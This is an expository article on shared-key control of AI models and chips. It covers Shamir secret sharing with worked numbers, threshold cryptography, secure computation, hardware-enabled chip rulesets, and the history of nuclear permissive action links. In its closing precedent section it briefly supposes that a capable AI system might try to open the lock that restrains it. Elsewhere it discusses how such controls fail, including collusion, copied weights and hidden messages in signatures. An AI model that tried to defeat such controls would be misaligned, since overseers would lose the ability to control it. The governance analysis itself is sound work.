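# Cryptographic joint control of AI systems and compute through shared keys

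## What it means to put an AI system under shared keys

Under joint control, nobody can use an AI system, or the chips it runs on, unless several parties consent, each with its own cryptographic key. The keyholders may be states, companies, public institutions or other AI systems. Nuclear-armed states have long kept weapons behind locks that work on a similar principle. Joint control of AI is still at the proposal stage, and the proposals draw partly on cryptography from the late 1970s and partly on newer security hardware for AI chips.

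The proposals address a problem of trust between rivals. Suppose two states are racing to build an AI system far more capable than any in use today. Both would rather build it together, because they would share the cost and neither would have to skimp on safety tests for fear of coming second. But the finished system has to run in somebody's data centre, and a state that seized it would have little further need of its partner. Both governments can foresee this, so they keep racing, although both think that is the worse outcome.

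Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, analysed such situations as commitment problems. Both sides would prefer a particular deal to conflict, but at least one would have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Expecting to meet again does not help, because whoever is shot in the back cannot retaliate.

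This can happen even when neither side misjudges the other, and Fearon's model of preventive war shows how strong the effect can be. To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. Each would win a war today with probability 0.5, but from the next period on, the rising state would win with probability 0.9. War would reduce the declining state's total by 0.5. If the declining state fights now, it expects 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is everything today, worth 1, and after that no more than the declining state could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is worth 0.45 today. So the declining state fights for 4.5 rather than accept 1.45, although a permanent even split would have given it 5 and spared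 both states the war. The rising state would gladly promise that split, but it cannot make the promise believable.

Even a small concession is dangerous when the thing states are bargaining over is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they could not trust him not to use the advantage to press for more. A stake in an advanced AI project looks like this kind of concession. Powell (2006) showed that the commitment problems Fearon had described share one basic mechanism. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to states approaching superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

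Fearon noted that a rising state may have reason to limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so can remove its rival's reason to attack, but the limit has to be reliable. Shared keys are meant to provide such a limit by preventing the state that hosts an AI system from running it alone, so that the state would gain little by seizing the building.

### Three places to put the lock

A key can lock the stored model, the computation or the chips. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it. One approach is therefore to encrypt the weights and divide the means of decrypting them among several parties. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, describes a plan of this sort. (AGI is artificial general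 intelligence, which the note takes to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Nine founding members, including the United States, would each hold a part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the members, or six of the nine. The plan is meant to guard against defection by the US, which would have half of the project's computing power on its soil.

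Shared keys protect the weights only until six members agree to unlock them. Ordinary AI software cannot run on an encrypted file, so the keyholders must reassemble the key, decrypt the weights and load them into a data centre's memory. Whoever operates the machines can then copy the unencrypted weights. Encrypting the original again does not affect the copy, so the members cannot take back the access they granted. Forethought adds a second safeguard against the same danger, in case the US takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. It would put kill switches in the centres, within reach of the leadership of every founding member. These could stop a data centre but not the use of a copy that has already been moved elsewhere.

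Training makes the problem worse, because the party that trains a model in the ordinary way has the unencrypted weights in memory from the first day. Encrypting the finished file under shared keys comes too late to keep the weights from that party.

Locking stored weights still protects backup copies, and models that the parties have agreed to shelve, from thieves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights, so this protection has some value. But locking the stored weights is the least effective option against a partner who is present when the file is opened.

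Locking the computation means ensuring that the weights are never readable in one place, even while the model runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) calls this shared model governance, in which the parties distribute control over training or inference (running a trained model) so that none can proceed unless all agree. Every use therefore requires renewed consent, and any keyholder can stop the computation by ceasing to take part. The simplest version is model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the weights, unencrypted, and all must take part in running them. One party can then try to rebuild the missing part by training, starting from the part it holds. An important question is how much computing that would take, but Reuel and colleagues found little research on model splitting as a means of shared control.

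A lock on the chips controls the hardware rather than the model file. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a security processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. That processor can enforce a ruleset, a list of what the chip may and may not compute. Either the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states can hold the power to change the ruleset. One possible rule is that a large new training run needs the approval of several states. Another is that the chip will not run certain computations without an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Unlike a lock on existing weights, a lock on the chips covers models that nobody has trained yet. But it covers only the chips that carry it, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*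 (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists large stockpiles of chips without the mechanism as one way a state could get around the system.

### How to share a secret

Whatever the parties lock, they need to divide the key so that no single keyholder has all of it. Cutting the key into pieces works badly because someone who holds half of a 128-bit key has only 2^64 possibilities left to try, instead of 2^128.

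Padlocks are also an impractical way to require several people to act together. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs that many locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

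Shamir replaced the padlocks with a polynomial. (G. R. Blakley published a different and somewhat less efficient scheme the same year.) Take the number 42 as the secret, and let any two of three keyholders be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme, the dealer, picks a random number, say 17, and forms the line

f(x) = 42 + 17x modulo 97,

where "modulo 97" means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The keyholders receive the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. These are their shares. A fourth keyholder would get 42 + 68 = 110, which leaves 13. The dealer then destroys both the 42 and the 17.

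The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The line's height changes by the same amount at every step, so the first two keyholders can find the secret by subtracting one step from the first share: 59 − (76 − 59) = 2×59 − 76 = 42. The second and third can also get 42 from 3×76 − 2×93.

One share alone is consistent with every possible secret. The holder of 59 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. The secret could be 42 with a slope of 17, 0 with a slope of 59, 58 with a slope of 1, or 96 with a slope of 60, since 96 + 60 = 156 and 156 − 97 = 59. Each of the 97 candidates goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share gives its holder no reason to favour any candidate. Without the modulus, if the secret and slope were ordinary positive whole numbers, the holder could conclude that the secret was smaller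 than 59.

In the general version, a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n keyholders can recover the secret, but fewer cannot. This requires a polynomial of degree k − 1 (a line when k is 2, a parabola when k is 3) and a prime modulus larger than both the secret and the number of shares. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* explains that values at k points completely determine such a polynomial, while values at k − 1 points leave it completely unconstrained. Each share is no bigger than the secret. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note on a joint project, names this scheme as one way for the founding members to divide the weights.

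Secret sharing tolerates some loss and theft, which matters when the keyholders are states. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the secret survives the destruction of any two shares, and a spy who steals two learns nothing about it. Thefts could still add up over the years, so Shamir suggested replacing the shares from time to time, using a new polynomial with the same secret. If the dealer in the example switches to 42 + 5x, the new shares are 47, 52 and 57. A thief who took the old 59 from the first keyholder and later takes the new 52 from the second computes 2×59 − 52 = 66 instead of the secret, 42.

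The dealer is a weak point, since the dealer knew the whole secret and could have kept it. A hostile dealer could also hand out a false share. A third keyholder who received 90 instead of 93 would not notice until the lock had to open, when the first and third shares would together yield the wrong secret, 92. *Shamir Secret Sharing*, a set of cryptography notes, lists extensions that let keyholders check their shares for consistency. To do without a dealer, the parties must generate the key together, already divided into shares. Similarly, if no party is ever to hold the complete weights of a model, the parties must train it under joint control.

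### Using a key without reassembling it

Secret sharing alone has the same weakness as any lock on stored weights, because using the key means reassembling it, which exposes it. In Shamir's own example, a company gives each executive a magnetic card with one share of the key that signs its cheques. A machine reads any three cards, makes a temporary copy of the key, signs, and later destroys the copy. The executives don't have to trust each other, but they all have to trust the machine to destroy the copy. Cryptographers and chip designers have since found several ways to reduce or remove this exposure.

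A digital signature is a number attached to a message. Only the holder of a private key can produce it, and anyone can check it. A threshold signature requires at least k of the n keyholders to cooperate, each using a share of a common private key, and nobody ever holds the whole key. The IRTF's *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, a specification from a research body linked to the makers of internet standards, describes one way to do this. Threshold signatures lock permissions, such as an operating licence or a change to a chip's ruleset. They don't keep anything secret, and they work only if the device that checks the signature stops without one, so the parties must trust that device.

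Threshold schemes cover more than signing. NIST, the US standards agency, defines them as schemes in which parties jointly carry out an operation such as signing, decryption or key generation while the secret key stays divided among them (NIST, 2025). The agency is now collecting reference material on such schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) was published in final form in January, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October.

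Secure multiparty computation (MPC) extends the idea from keys to any computation. The parties compute on data held in shares and learn only the result. Addition shows how this is possible. If the same three keyholders also receive shares in a second secret, 10, using the line 10 + 3x, they get 13, 16 and 19. Each adds their two shares, which makes 72, 92 and 15 (112 − 97). The first two can then compute 2×72 − 92 = 52, the sum of the secrets, without either having seen 42 or 10. Multiplication is harder and slower because the parties have to exchange messages.

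MPC therefore locks the computation itself. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) ran image-recognition models this way on three servers, with both the model and the data split into shares. Any two servers together could have reconstructed them, but no single server could. The protocol therefore required that the servers not collude, and it protected only against a single "semi-honest" server, one that follows the rules while trying to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Those conditions may be reasonable for three cloud providers under contract, but a rival state might send false messages. Protocols that withstand this exist but require more work. MPC also does not hide what the outputs reveal, and an AI model that answers many questions reveals a good deal about itself.

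Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data that it cannot read and leaves the result encrypted too. One machine can then hold and run the entire encrypted model, but its answers are unreadable until the keyholders decrypt them. Reuel and colleagues describe a version in which decrypting a result takes the private keys of all the parties, so the shared keys lock the output. The parties need not trust the machine's owner to keep the weights secret, but they must trust the encryption. They must also be careful about what they agree to decrypt, because in a straightforward version the keys that decrypt an answer would also decrypt the weights. Homomorphic encryption and MPC both slow the computation down severely.

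A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip, meant to keep code and keys safe even from the chip's owner. It plays a role similar to Shamir's cheque-signing machine, but is designed to be trustworthy. The parties load an agreed program into it, the chip issues evidence of which program is running, and each party releases its share only to that program. The weights are unencrypted inside the enclave, so the computation runs at close to normal speed. However, security now depends on the chip's engineering, and everyone has to trust whoever designed and made it. Reuel and colleagues noted that independent tests had uncovered numerous potential vulnerabilities in the enclaves of ordinary processors, and that the enclaves then appearing on AI chips had been tested too little for anyone to know how secure they were. For rivals who cannot agree on a manufacturer, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing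 everything through two security processors, one built by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure both sides trust, possibly one nested inside another.

### What the secrecy rests on

In the worked example, the holder of share 59 could learn nothing about the secret from it, even with unlimited computing power, because all 97 possible answers fit the share. Cryptographers call this unconditional, or information-theoretic, security. It depends on the dealer's number having been truly random, but on no other mathematical assumption.

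Most cryptography in daily use offers only computational security, which rests on a belief that some problem is hard to solve. An encrypted file usually has one correct decryption, and a computer that tried every key would find it. The file is safe because trying every key would take far too long and nobody knows a shortcut. Digital signatures are always limited to computational security, since anyone who can check a signature could in principle try candidates until one passed. Practical homomorphic encryption has the same limit. MPC can offer either computational security or security against unlimited computing power, depending on the protocol and on how many of the parties are honest.

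*Shamir Secret Sharing* distinguishes two methods of checking for a cheating dealer. Paul Feldman's relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem (finding the exponent in a certain kind of modular equation), so anyone who solved it could read the secret. Torben Pedersen's hides the secret unconditionally, and solving the problem would only let a dealer pass off inconsistent shares as good ones.

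A joint project could easily end up with the weaker guarantee without noticing. Model weights are very large files, so it is convenient to encrypt them with a short key and share the key among the keyholders. The shares of the key are then unconditionally secure, but the encrypted file is not, and anyone who copies it can keep it until a faster computer or a better algorithm can break the encryption. Sharing the weights themselves avoids this, but every keyholder must then store a share as large as the whole model. The extra storage may be worthwhile for a secret that has to last decades or withstand an adversary much better at mathematics than anyone alive.

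No mathematics can remove the other assumption, that fewer than k keyholders collude. IRTF states it for threshold schemes in general, as the assumption that an adversary can corrupt fewer participants than the threshold. Corruption includes theft, bribery and coercion as well as willing conspiracy, because what matters is how many shares one party obtains. The assumption can fail without being detected. In the example, two of the three keyholders can meet in private, compute 2×59 − 76 and learn the secret, and the third has no way to tell.

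The assumption that keyholders won't collude is easy to believe when two rivals each hold one of two required shares, because they are hostile to each other. It is harder to believe if they add a neutral third keyholder and let any two of the three act, because each rival then needs to win over only the neutral party.

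## The nuclear precedent: permissive action links and the two-person rule

The closest working precedent for joint control comes from nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must act together to take a dangerous step, such as launching a missile. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the code. Gus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, led the group that developed the first PAL. In a Sandia Lab News interview, *Gus Simmons* (2024), he described the aim as separating possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it. Two rivals who kept a shared AI system in one rival's data centre would need the same separation.

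### American warheads on allied soil

In the 1950s the United States feared a massive Soviet tank attack on Western Europe. Keeping an army there large enough to stop one was politically impossible, so the United States placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies instead. By law only the president could authorise their use, but according to a secret American paper, *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, the agreements with the host countries neither defined nor implied a method of US control. A typical clause made the US responsible for custody of the weapons and provided for American personnel in the host country.

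Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took an interest in coded locks from 1960, when two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, began to study them. Some committee members inspected NATO bases at the end of that year. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) quotes an account of what the inspectors saw on a runway in Germany (or possibly Turkey). A plane stood ready to take off with working nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

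The committee recommended electronic locks. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM-160). (The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, not after it as Anderson says.) Kennedy attached a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things such a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle, or keep a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

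Wiesner thought the available hardware would stop a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops. Protection against a foreign power would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed those yet. A state that hosts a jointly controlled AI system is in the same position as that foreign power, so protection like that of the first PALs would not be enough for AI rivals.

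Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which covered weapons assigned to allied forces, including British forces, and American weapons committed to NATO. Installation was to be complete by August 1964, at a cost of about $23 million. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority in March 1963, but the work ran years late. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, has pieced together the history of PALs from public and declassified sources. His *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, when the army and the air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American warheads. In 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

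In the meantime the president had to rely on orders. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy wanted to be sure that American personnel at the Jupiter missile bases in Turkey would not fire without his personal authorisation, even if the Soviets attacked them. According to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, he told Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze to have the Joint Chiefs of Staff issue new instructions, and two days later he asked Nitze whether they had.

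### Why the generals objected, and why they gave in

Senior officers opposed the plan because they resented the idea that the president could not trust them and saw the lock as one more part that could fail. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier. According to Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, some of the hostility was political, as many generals thought Kennedy was too young and too liberal.

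Wiesner had already answered the worry about reliability. He wrote that the mechanism was too simple to make the weapons less dependable, so the remaining risk was that the number needed to unlock them would not arrive in time. Washington could adjust that risk by deciding how far down the chain of command to keep the number. If necessary, the American custodian in the field could hold it, and the weapon would be as ready as before. This answer works only for a lock with one owner, because in an arrangement between rivals, neither side could make the number more widely available on its own when a crisis made it nervous.

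According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the restriction PALs imposed because it gave them a military advantage. NATO planned to stop Soviet tanks near the West German border with small nuclear weapons, but Soviet forces might overrun the units there early in a war. Sending the weapons forward would have been too dangerous without PALs, which removed the risk that the enemy would capture and use them.

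Accounts differ about whom the locks were meant to stop. Anderson puts a rogue American officer first among Wiesner's concerns. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argued that the locks were meant to guard against allies and enemy capture, and that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept locks against his own officers. Wiesner's memorandum fits Bellovin's reading better. It lists a deranged individual first, but only because that was the easiest problem to solve. Kennedy's order also left out weapons based in the United States. But Wiesner named unauthorised use by American forces as a danger, and the order covered weapons in American hands in Europe.

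### What is publicly known about the lock

Much of the design remains secret, and Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work inside. Some features are on record, though. The first models were mechanical combination locks and electromechanical switches that accepted a number. Some four-digit combination locks allowed split knowledge, in which two custodians each knew half of the number. Later codes had six digits and then twelve.

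A split code, like a split cryptographic key, is easier to guess for someone who holds half of it. A custodian who knows two of the four digits has only 100 combinations left to try. Later PALs reduced this danger by disabling the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If a thief had ten tries at a six-digit code (the real limits are not public), the chance of success would be one in 100,000. Such a short code is acceptable because the device limits the number of guesses. An encrypted file has no such limit, so anyone who copies it can keep guessing indefinitely, and its key has to be far longer.

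A thief might also try to bypass the lock. With early PALs this was difficult but possible, and some carried false markings to mislead anyone who didn't have the manual. Engineers responded by burying the lock inside the weapon and surrounding the sensitive parts with a barrier that detects tampering. Anderson describes penalty mechanisms that ruin the weapon when someone breaks in. He quotes a standard that a thief who has the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory should still be unable to set it off without the code. The designers also assumed that a government that stole a shipment of bombs would willingly sacrifice several of them, and some of its technicians, to get one working weapon.

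Accounts of how the code acts inside the weapon are mostly inference. Bellovin inferred from the literature on nuclear safety that the PAL interrupts the electrical path needed for detonation. A 1961 proposal by Agnew, which Bellovin obtained later, supports the general idea. Agnew proposed putting a coded receiver in an inaccessible part of the weapon, where it would interrupt the arming circuits until the right signal arrived. Bellovin also considered whether recent PALs encrypt some of the data that the weapon needs to fire. He found no published evidence that they encrypt the timings of the explosives.

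A switch only blocks the way, so someone who can open the device far enough can bypass it. If the device holds essential information only in encrypted form, bypassing the switch achieves nothing, because that information is still missing. This difference also matters for AI, where a ruleset that a chip's security processor enforces works like the switch, while keeping weights encrypted or split into shares works like encrypting the device's essential information.

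### The eight zeros

Even a good lock fails if its operators leave it open. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, wrote that the eight-digit code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles had been 00000000 until 1977. He thought the Air Force worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might delay an authorised one. Ten years later, members of Congress asked the military about this, and it replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

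Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 technical manual instructed crews to keep the eight code dials at 00000000 under normal conditions. To unlock the missiles in a war, a crew member turned a switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, completed in August 1978, describes a programme to remove the "launch enable code" from the launch centres and install new panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order. The 1978 checklist was the first to include a step for entering a code.

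Both sides may be right. The 1973 manual also refers to a "secure code" that the panel transmitted when the crew member turned the switch. This wording and the later decision to remove a code from the launch centres suggest that the equipment stored a real code and that the zeros were only the dial setting that made it available. If so, the Air Force could truthfully deny that the code was eight zeros. The distinction made no difference to security, because the crew needed nothing from outside the room.

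This story falls short of proving that soldiers will sabotage a lock they dislike, though people often tell it as proof. Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on it. The Computers Are Bad blog post *nuclear safety* (2023) suggests that the zeros belonged to a transitional stage, after the hardware had arrived but before the lock was officially in service. However, Bellovin pointed out in a 2013 comment on the weblog Making Light that the writer Eric Schlosser had confirmed Blair's account with someone else. It seems safe to conclude that Strategic Air Command had panels with code dials and for years ran them in a way that provided no protection.

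Bellovin credits Blair, who had warned Congress, with ending the practice. But Blair reads the 1977 history as showing that Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so one officer would have to sleep while the other stayed on duty, and the two-person rule would no longer protect the missiles. A code from outside replaced the check that the second officer had provided. As with the weapons near the German border, the military embraced a lock once it made something else possible, in this case a reduction in crews.

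Rivals would find it harder to drift into such an arrangement, because a side that wanted the lock left open would not hold the other side's key share. But if both sides came to find the lock a nuisance, they could agree to approve everything in advance, which would make it as ineffective as a code of eight zeros.

Bellovin also objected that Blair's story did not concern PALs. A PAL is inside the warhead, behind the tamper barrier. The Minuteman code belonged to what specialists call a use control system, which governs the missile and its launch. Blair later told Bellovin that he had blurred the distinction on purpose because few readers would know it, and that in the silos the same coded switch armed both the missile and the warhead. Bellovin still concluded that a thief who took the warhead out of its silo could have used it. A lock on a machine does not protect what someone can remove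 from it, and model weights are much easier to remove than a warhead.

### Who could have overridden each arrangement

The two-person rule works inside a single chain of command. Today a Minuteman crew must receive a code before it can enable a missile. Missile crews then send "launch votes" by turning their keys, as Air Force Global Strike Command explains, and two votes launch the missile. The rule protects a government from its own employees but does not restrain the government itself, since a superior can order both officers to act. Anderson notes that dual control applies only below the level of the president.

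Officers could also defeat the two-person rule. Blair writes that crews slept on duty long before the rules allowed it. Bellovin has read that launch officers worked out how one person could perform the step meant for two. In both cases, the officers were coping with long, boring shifts, not conspiring.

Adding more people to a check does not always make it more reliable. If five people check the same thing and each misses an error one time in ten, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times, if their mistakes are independent. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that everyone took for dummies, and for 36 hours nobody knew they were missing. Anderson lists five checks that should have caught the mistake, each of which someone had skipped or done carelessly, because people tend to relax when they expect others to check. The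 same could happen to a committee of keyholders that regularly approves routine requests.

The rule can allow one dissenter to block a launch. On 27 October 1962 an American destroyer group dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed all three senior officers on board, including himself, to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Under a two-of-three rule, the captain would have needed only one of the other two. O'Reilly's *Threshold Schemes*, a textbook chapter, mentions reports that Russia has used such a rule for launching missiles.

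A PAL on a weapon in an allied country divides control unequally between the two states. The host has the weapon and often the aircraft to deliver it, while the United States has the code and can refuse to unlock the weapon. The host can refuse to fly, but the United States can send the code to its own custodian without asking the host and give the weapon to an American crew. If the host tried to take the weapon for itself, the lock would only have to hold until American forces or diplomacy could intervene.

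The Thor missiles in Britain came closer to equal control. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 of these American missiles from bases in England, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could properly use the weapon alone. The two governments had also agreed that any launch would be a joint decision. But the keys worked switches at the launch site rather than a coded lock inside the warhead, so each veto depended largely on who controlled the site. The British had the missiles, the crews and the surrounding countryside, and the Americans had officers guarding the warheads. To cheat, either government would have had to overpower or trick a small number of allied soldiers, and the alliance was the main restraint on both.

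The Multilateral Force would have gone further. In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a NATO fleet of surface ships armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. Each ship would have a crew from several countries, so that no government could seize it without confronting the others' sailors. The United States intended to keep a veto over any launch. The plan died in the mid-1960s, before the allies had agreed on how they would vote. One difficulty was that it would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons less than twenty years after the Second World War. Bellovin notes that the Soviets found this prospect extremely threatening. Similarly, putting an AI project under shared keys might reassure the two powers that hold a veto but alarm a third that does not.

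### From locks to shared secrets

Simmons connects these locks with the cryptography of joint control. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990), a paper from a 1988 conference, presents threshold schemes such as Shamir's as a natural generalisation of the two-person rule. Simmons argued that when nobody in a system is certain to be trustworthy, the only remedy is redundancy, with several people required to agree.

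He also thought that a plain k-of-n threshold was too crude in practice. His example was a treaty under which an action needs the consent of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team. A four-of-n threshold would let four Americans act alone. Simmons used a more general, geometric construction to prevent this, but dividing the secret between the countries first is simpler. Suppose again that the secret is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The American part is 30 and the Russian part is 12. Three Americans receive points on the line 30 + 8x, which are 38, 46 and 54, and three Russians receive points on 12 + 21x, which are 33, 54 and 75. The first two Americans recover 2×38 − 46 = 30, the first two Russians recover 2×33 − 54 = 12, and adding the two parts gives 42. The whole American team on its own can recover only the 30, so the secret could still be any of the 97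 possible values.

Simmons described another refinement, in which the keyholders cannot open the weapon, even if they all conspire, until headquarters sends one more piece of information. If the weapon opens to 67, the two teams' combined 42 is useless until headquarters sends 25. If headquarters sent 60 instead, the total would be 102, or 5 after subtracting 97, which could open a different group of weapons. Officials can hand out the shares in peacetime and need to transmit only one short number in an emergency.

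Shared keys can also keep a weapon usable when its owner is under attack. Anderson recounts that from the late 1970s, American planners feared a Soviet strike on Washington might kill everyone who could authorise a response, leaving the arsenal intact but unusable. Secret sharing offered a backup by letting combinations of officials or field commanders jointly arm weapons. There had to be enough keyholders for two to survive and reach their posts. Britain solved the same problem more simply for its submarines, by leaving the arming material in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister.

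Some cryptographers believe that PALs led to the invention of public-key cryptography. This method uses pairs of keys, so a device can check an order with one key without containing the other key needed to issue it. At an event for Simmons's retirement, Jim Frazer, a former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that NSAM-160 had been the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Simmons agreed, although he had said five minutes earlier that he first learned of the idea from a magazine column.

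Bellovin looked for proof but found none. The declassified parts of the memorandum contain nothing about public-key cryptography, and PAL codes are too short for any known public-key system. His best guess was that the NSA arrived at digital signatures because it needed to prove who had sent an arming order. This is reasonable, since a technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery should not learn how to unlock the others. Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography for this purpose, but that is not evidence of where the technique originated.

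Sandia's less famous work on arms control treaties is in one respect a better precedent than PALs, because the two parties were enemies. To monitor a ban on nuclear tests, each side would have to accept sealed seismometers on its own territory and trust the data from those on the other side's. In the design Anderson describes, each instrument would sign its data digitally, using a key it generated only after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise a government could disown an embarrassing signal by claiming that an official had defected with the key. To guard against hidden functions, one side would build several instruments and the other would take some of them apart. If one of ten instruments were rigged and the inspectors dismantled nine at random, they would miss the rigged one only one time in ten.

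Even so, a signature could leak secret information. Under President Carter, American planners considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviets would not know which to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send one signed bit showing whether the silo held a missile, without revealing which silo it was. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify the silo, since 2^10 is 1,024. Simmons found that some signature schemes let the signer hide such a message in a valid signature through the choice of random numbers. The two countries never built the system, but rivals who let each other's security processors sign reports about their AI chips would have to rule out hidden messages of this kind, for example by choosing a signature scheme that uses no random numbers.

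### How far the precedent reaches

With PALs, one state designed the weapon, built the lock and issued the codes. The host country did not need to trust the lock, because the lock was there to restrain the host. Joint control of AI would require both sides to trust the same mechanism, and PALs provide little experience of that. The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets preferred to rely on guards from rival organisations: the military, the KGB and a political officer. China asked for the technology in the 1990s, but Agnew told Bellovin that State Department lawyers had turned the request down because sharing it would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

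An intruder could also have much more time with AI chips than with a warhead. Someone who steals a warhead has to open it before its owners find it, so it is enough for the weapon to disable itself after a clumsy attempt. A state that hosts a data centre could study the chips for years, and it would have thousands of identical ones, so it could ruin some while learning how they work.

The greatest difference is that a nuclear weapon deters an enemy even while locked, and its owners hope never to enter the code. It also cannot try to open the lock itself, as a capable AI system might. An AI system is useful only when it runs, so its keyholders would have to consent every day. This makes it much more pressing to find a way to restore the lock after release, a problem Simmons never solved for nuclear weapons. In his last years at Sandia, he looked for a way to lock them again after a president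 had released them, so that a war could stop before both sides had used everything. He studied codes that would release some weapons and not others, but by the time he retired he had found no effective way for a president to regain control of unlocked weapons.

Expiring permissions would solve part of that problem for AI chips, though they would do nothing about copied weights. If nobody renews a chip's operating licence, the chip locks again without any further order. No general would have accepted this for a missile, since a broken radio link could disarm the country during a war. For a data centre, an interruption would usually be expensive but not disastrous.

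## The case for rivals jointly licensing AI chips

One reason to build a joint lock into chips is that chips are hard to obtain. Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a model's weights can copy it and send it around the world in minutes, but a chip has to be manufactured, shipped and powered, and owning one does not help anyone make another. A rule for high-end AI chips would also leave almost all other computing unaffected. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reported that as of 2023 high-end data-centre chips for AI made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, or fewer than one in 400,000.

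Only a handful of companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the most advanced chipmaking machines. TSMC accounted for over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. If China's own chipmakers joined in, a lock that these companies built into their products would reach almost every serious competitor in AI. Those competitors all need the chips, both to train models and to run them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade.

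Governments already restrict exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons, but those materials have no built-in way to check who is using them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that chips are different because manufacturers can design them to report their location, lock after tampering, or require regular permission to keep working.

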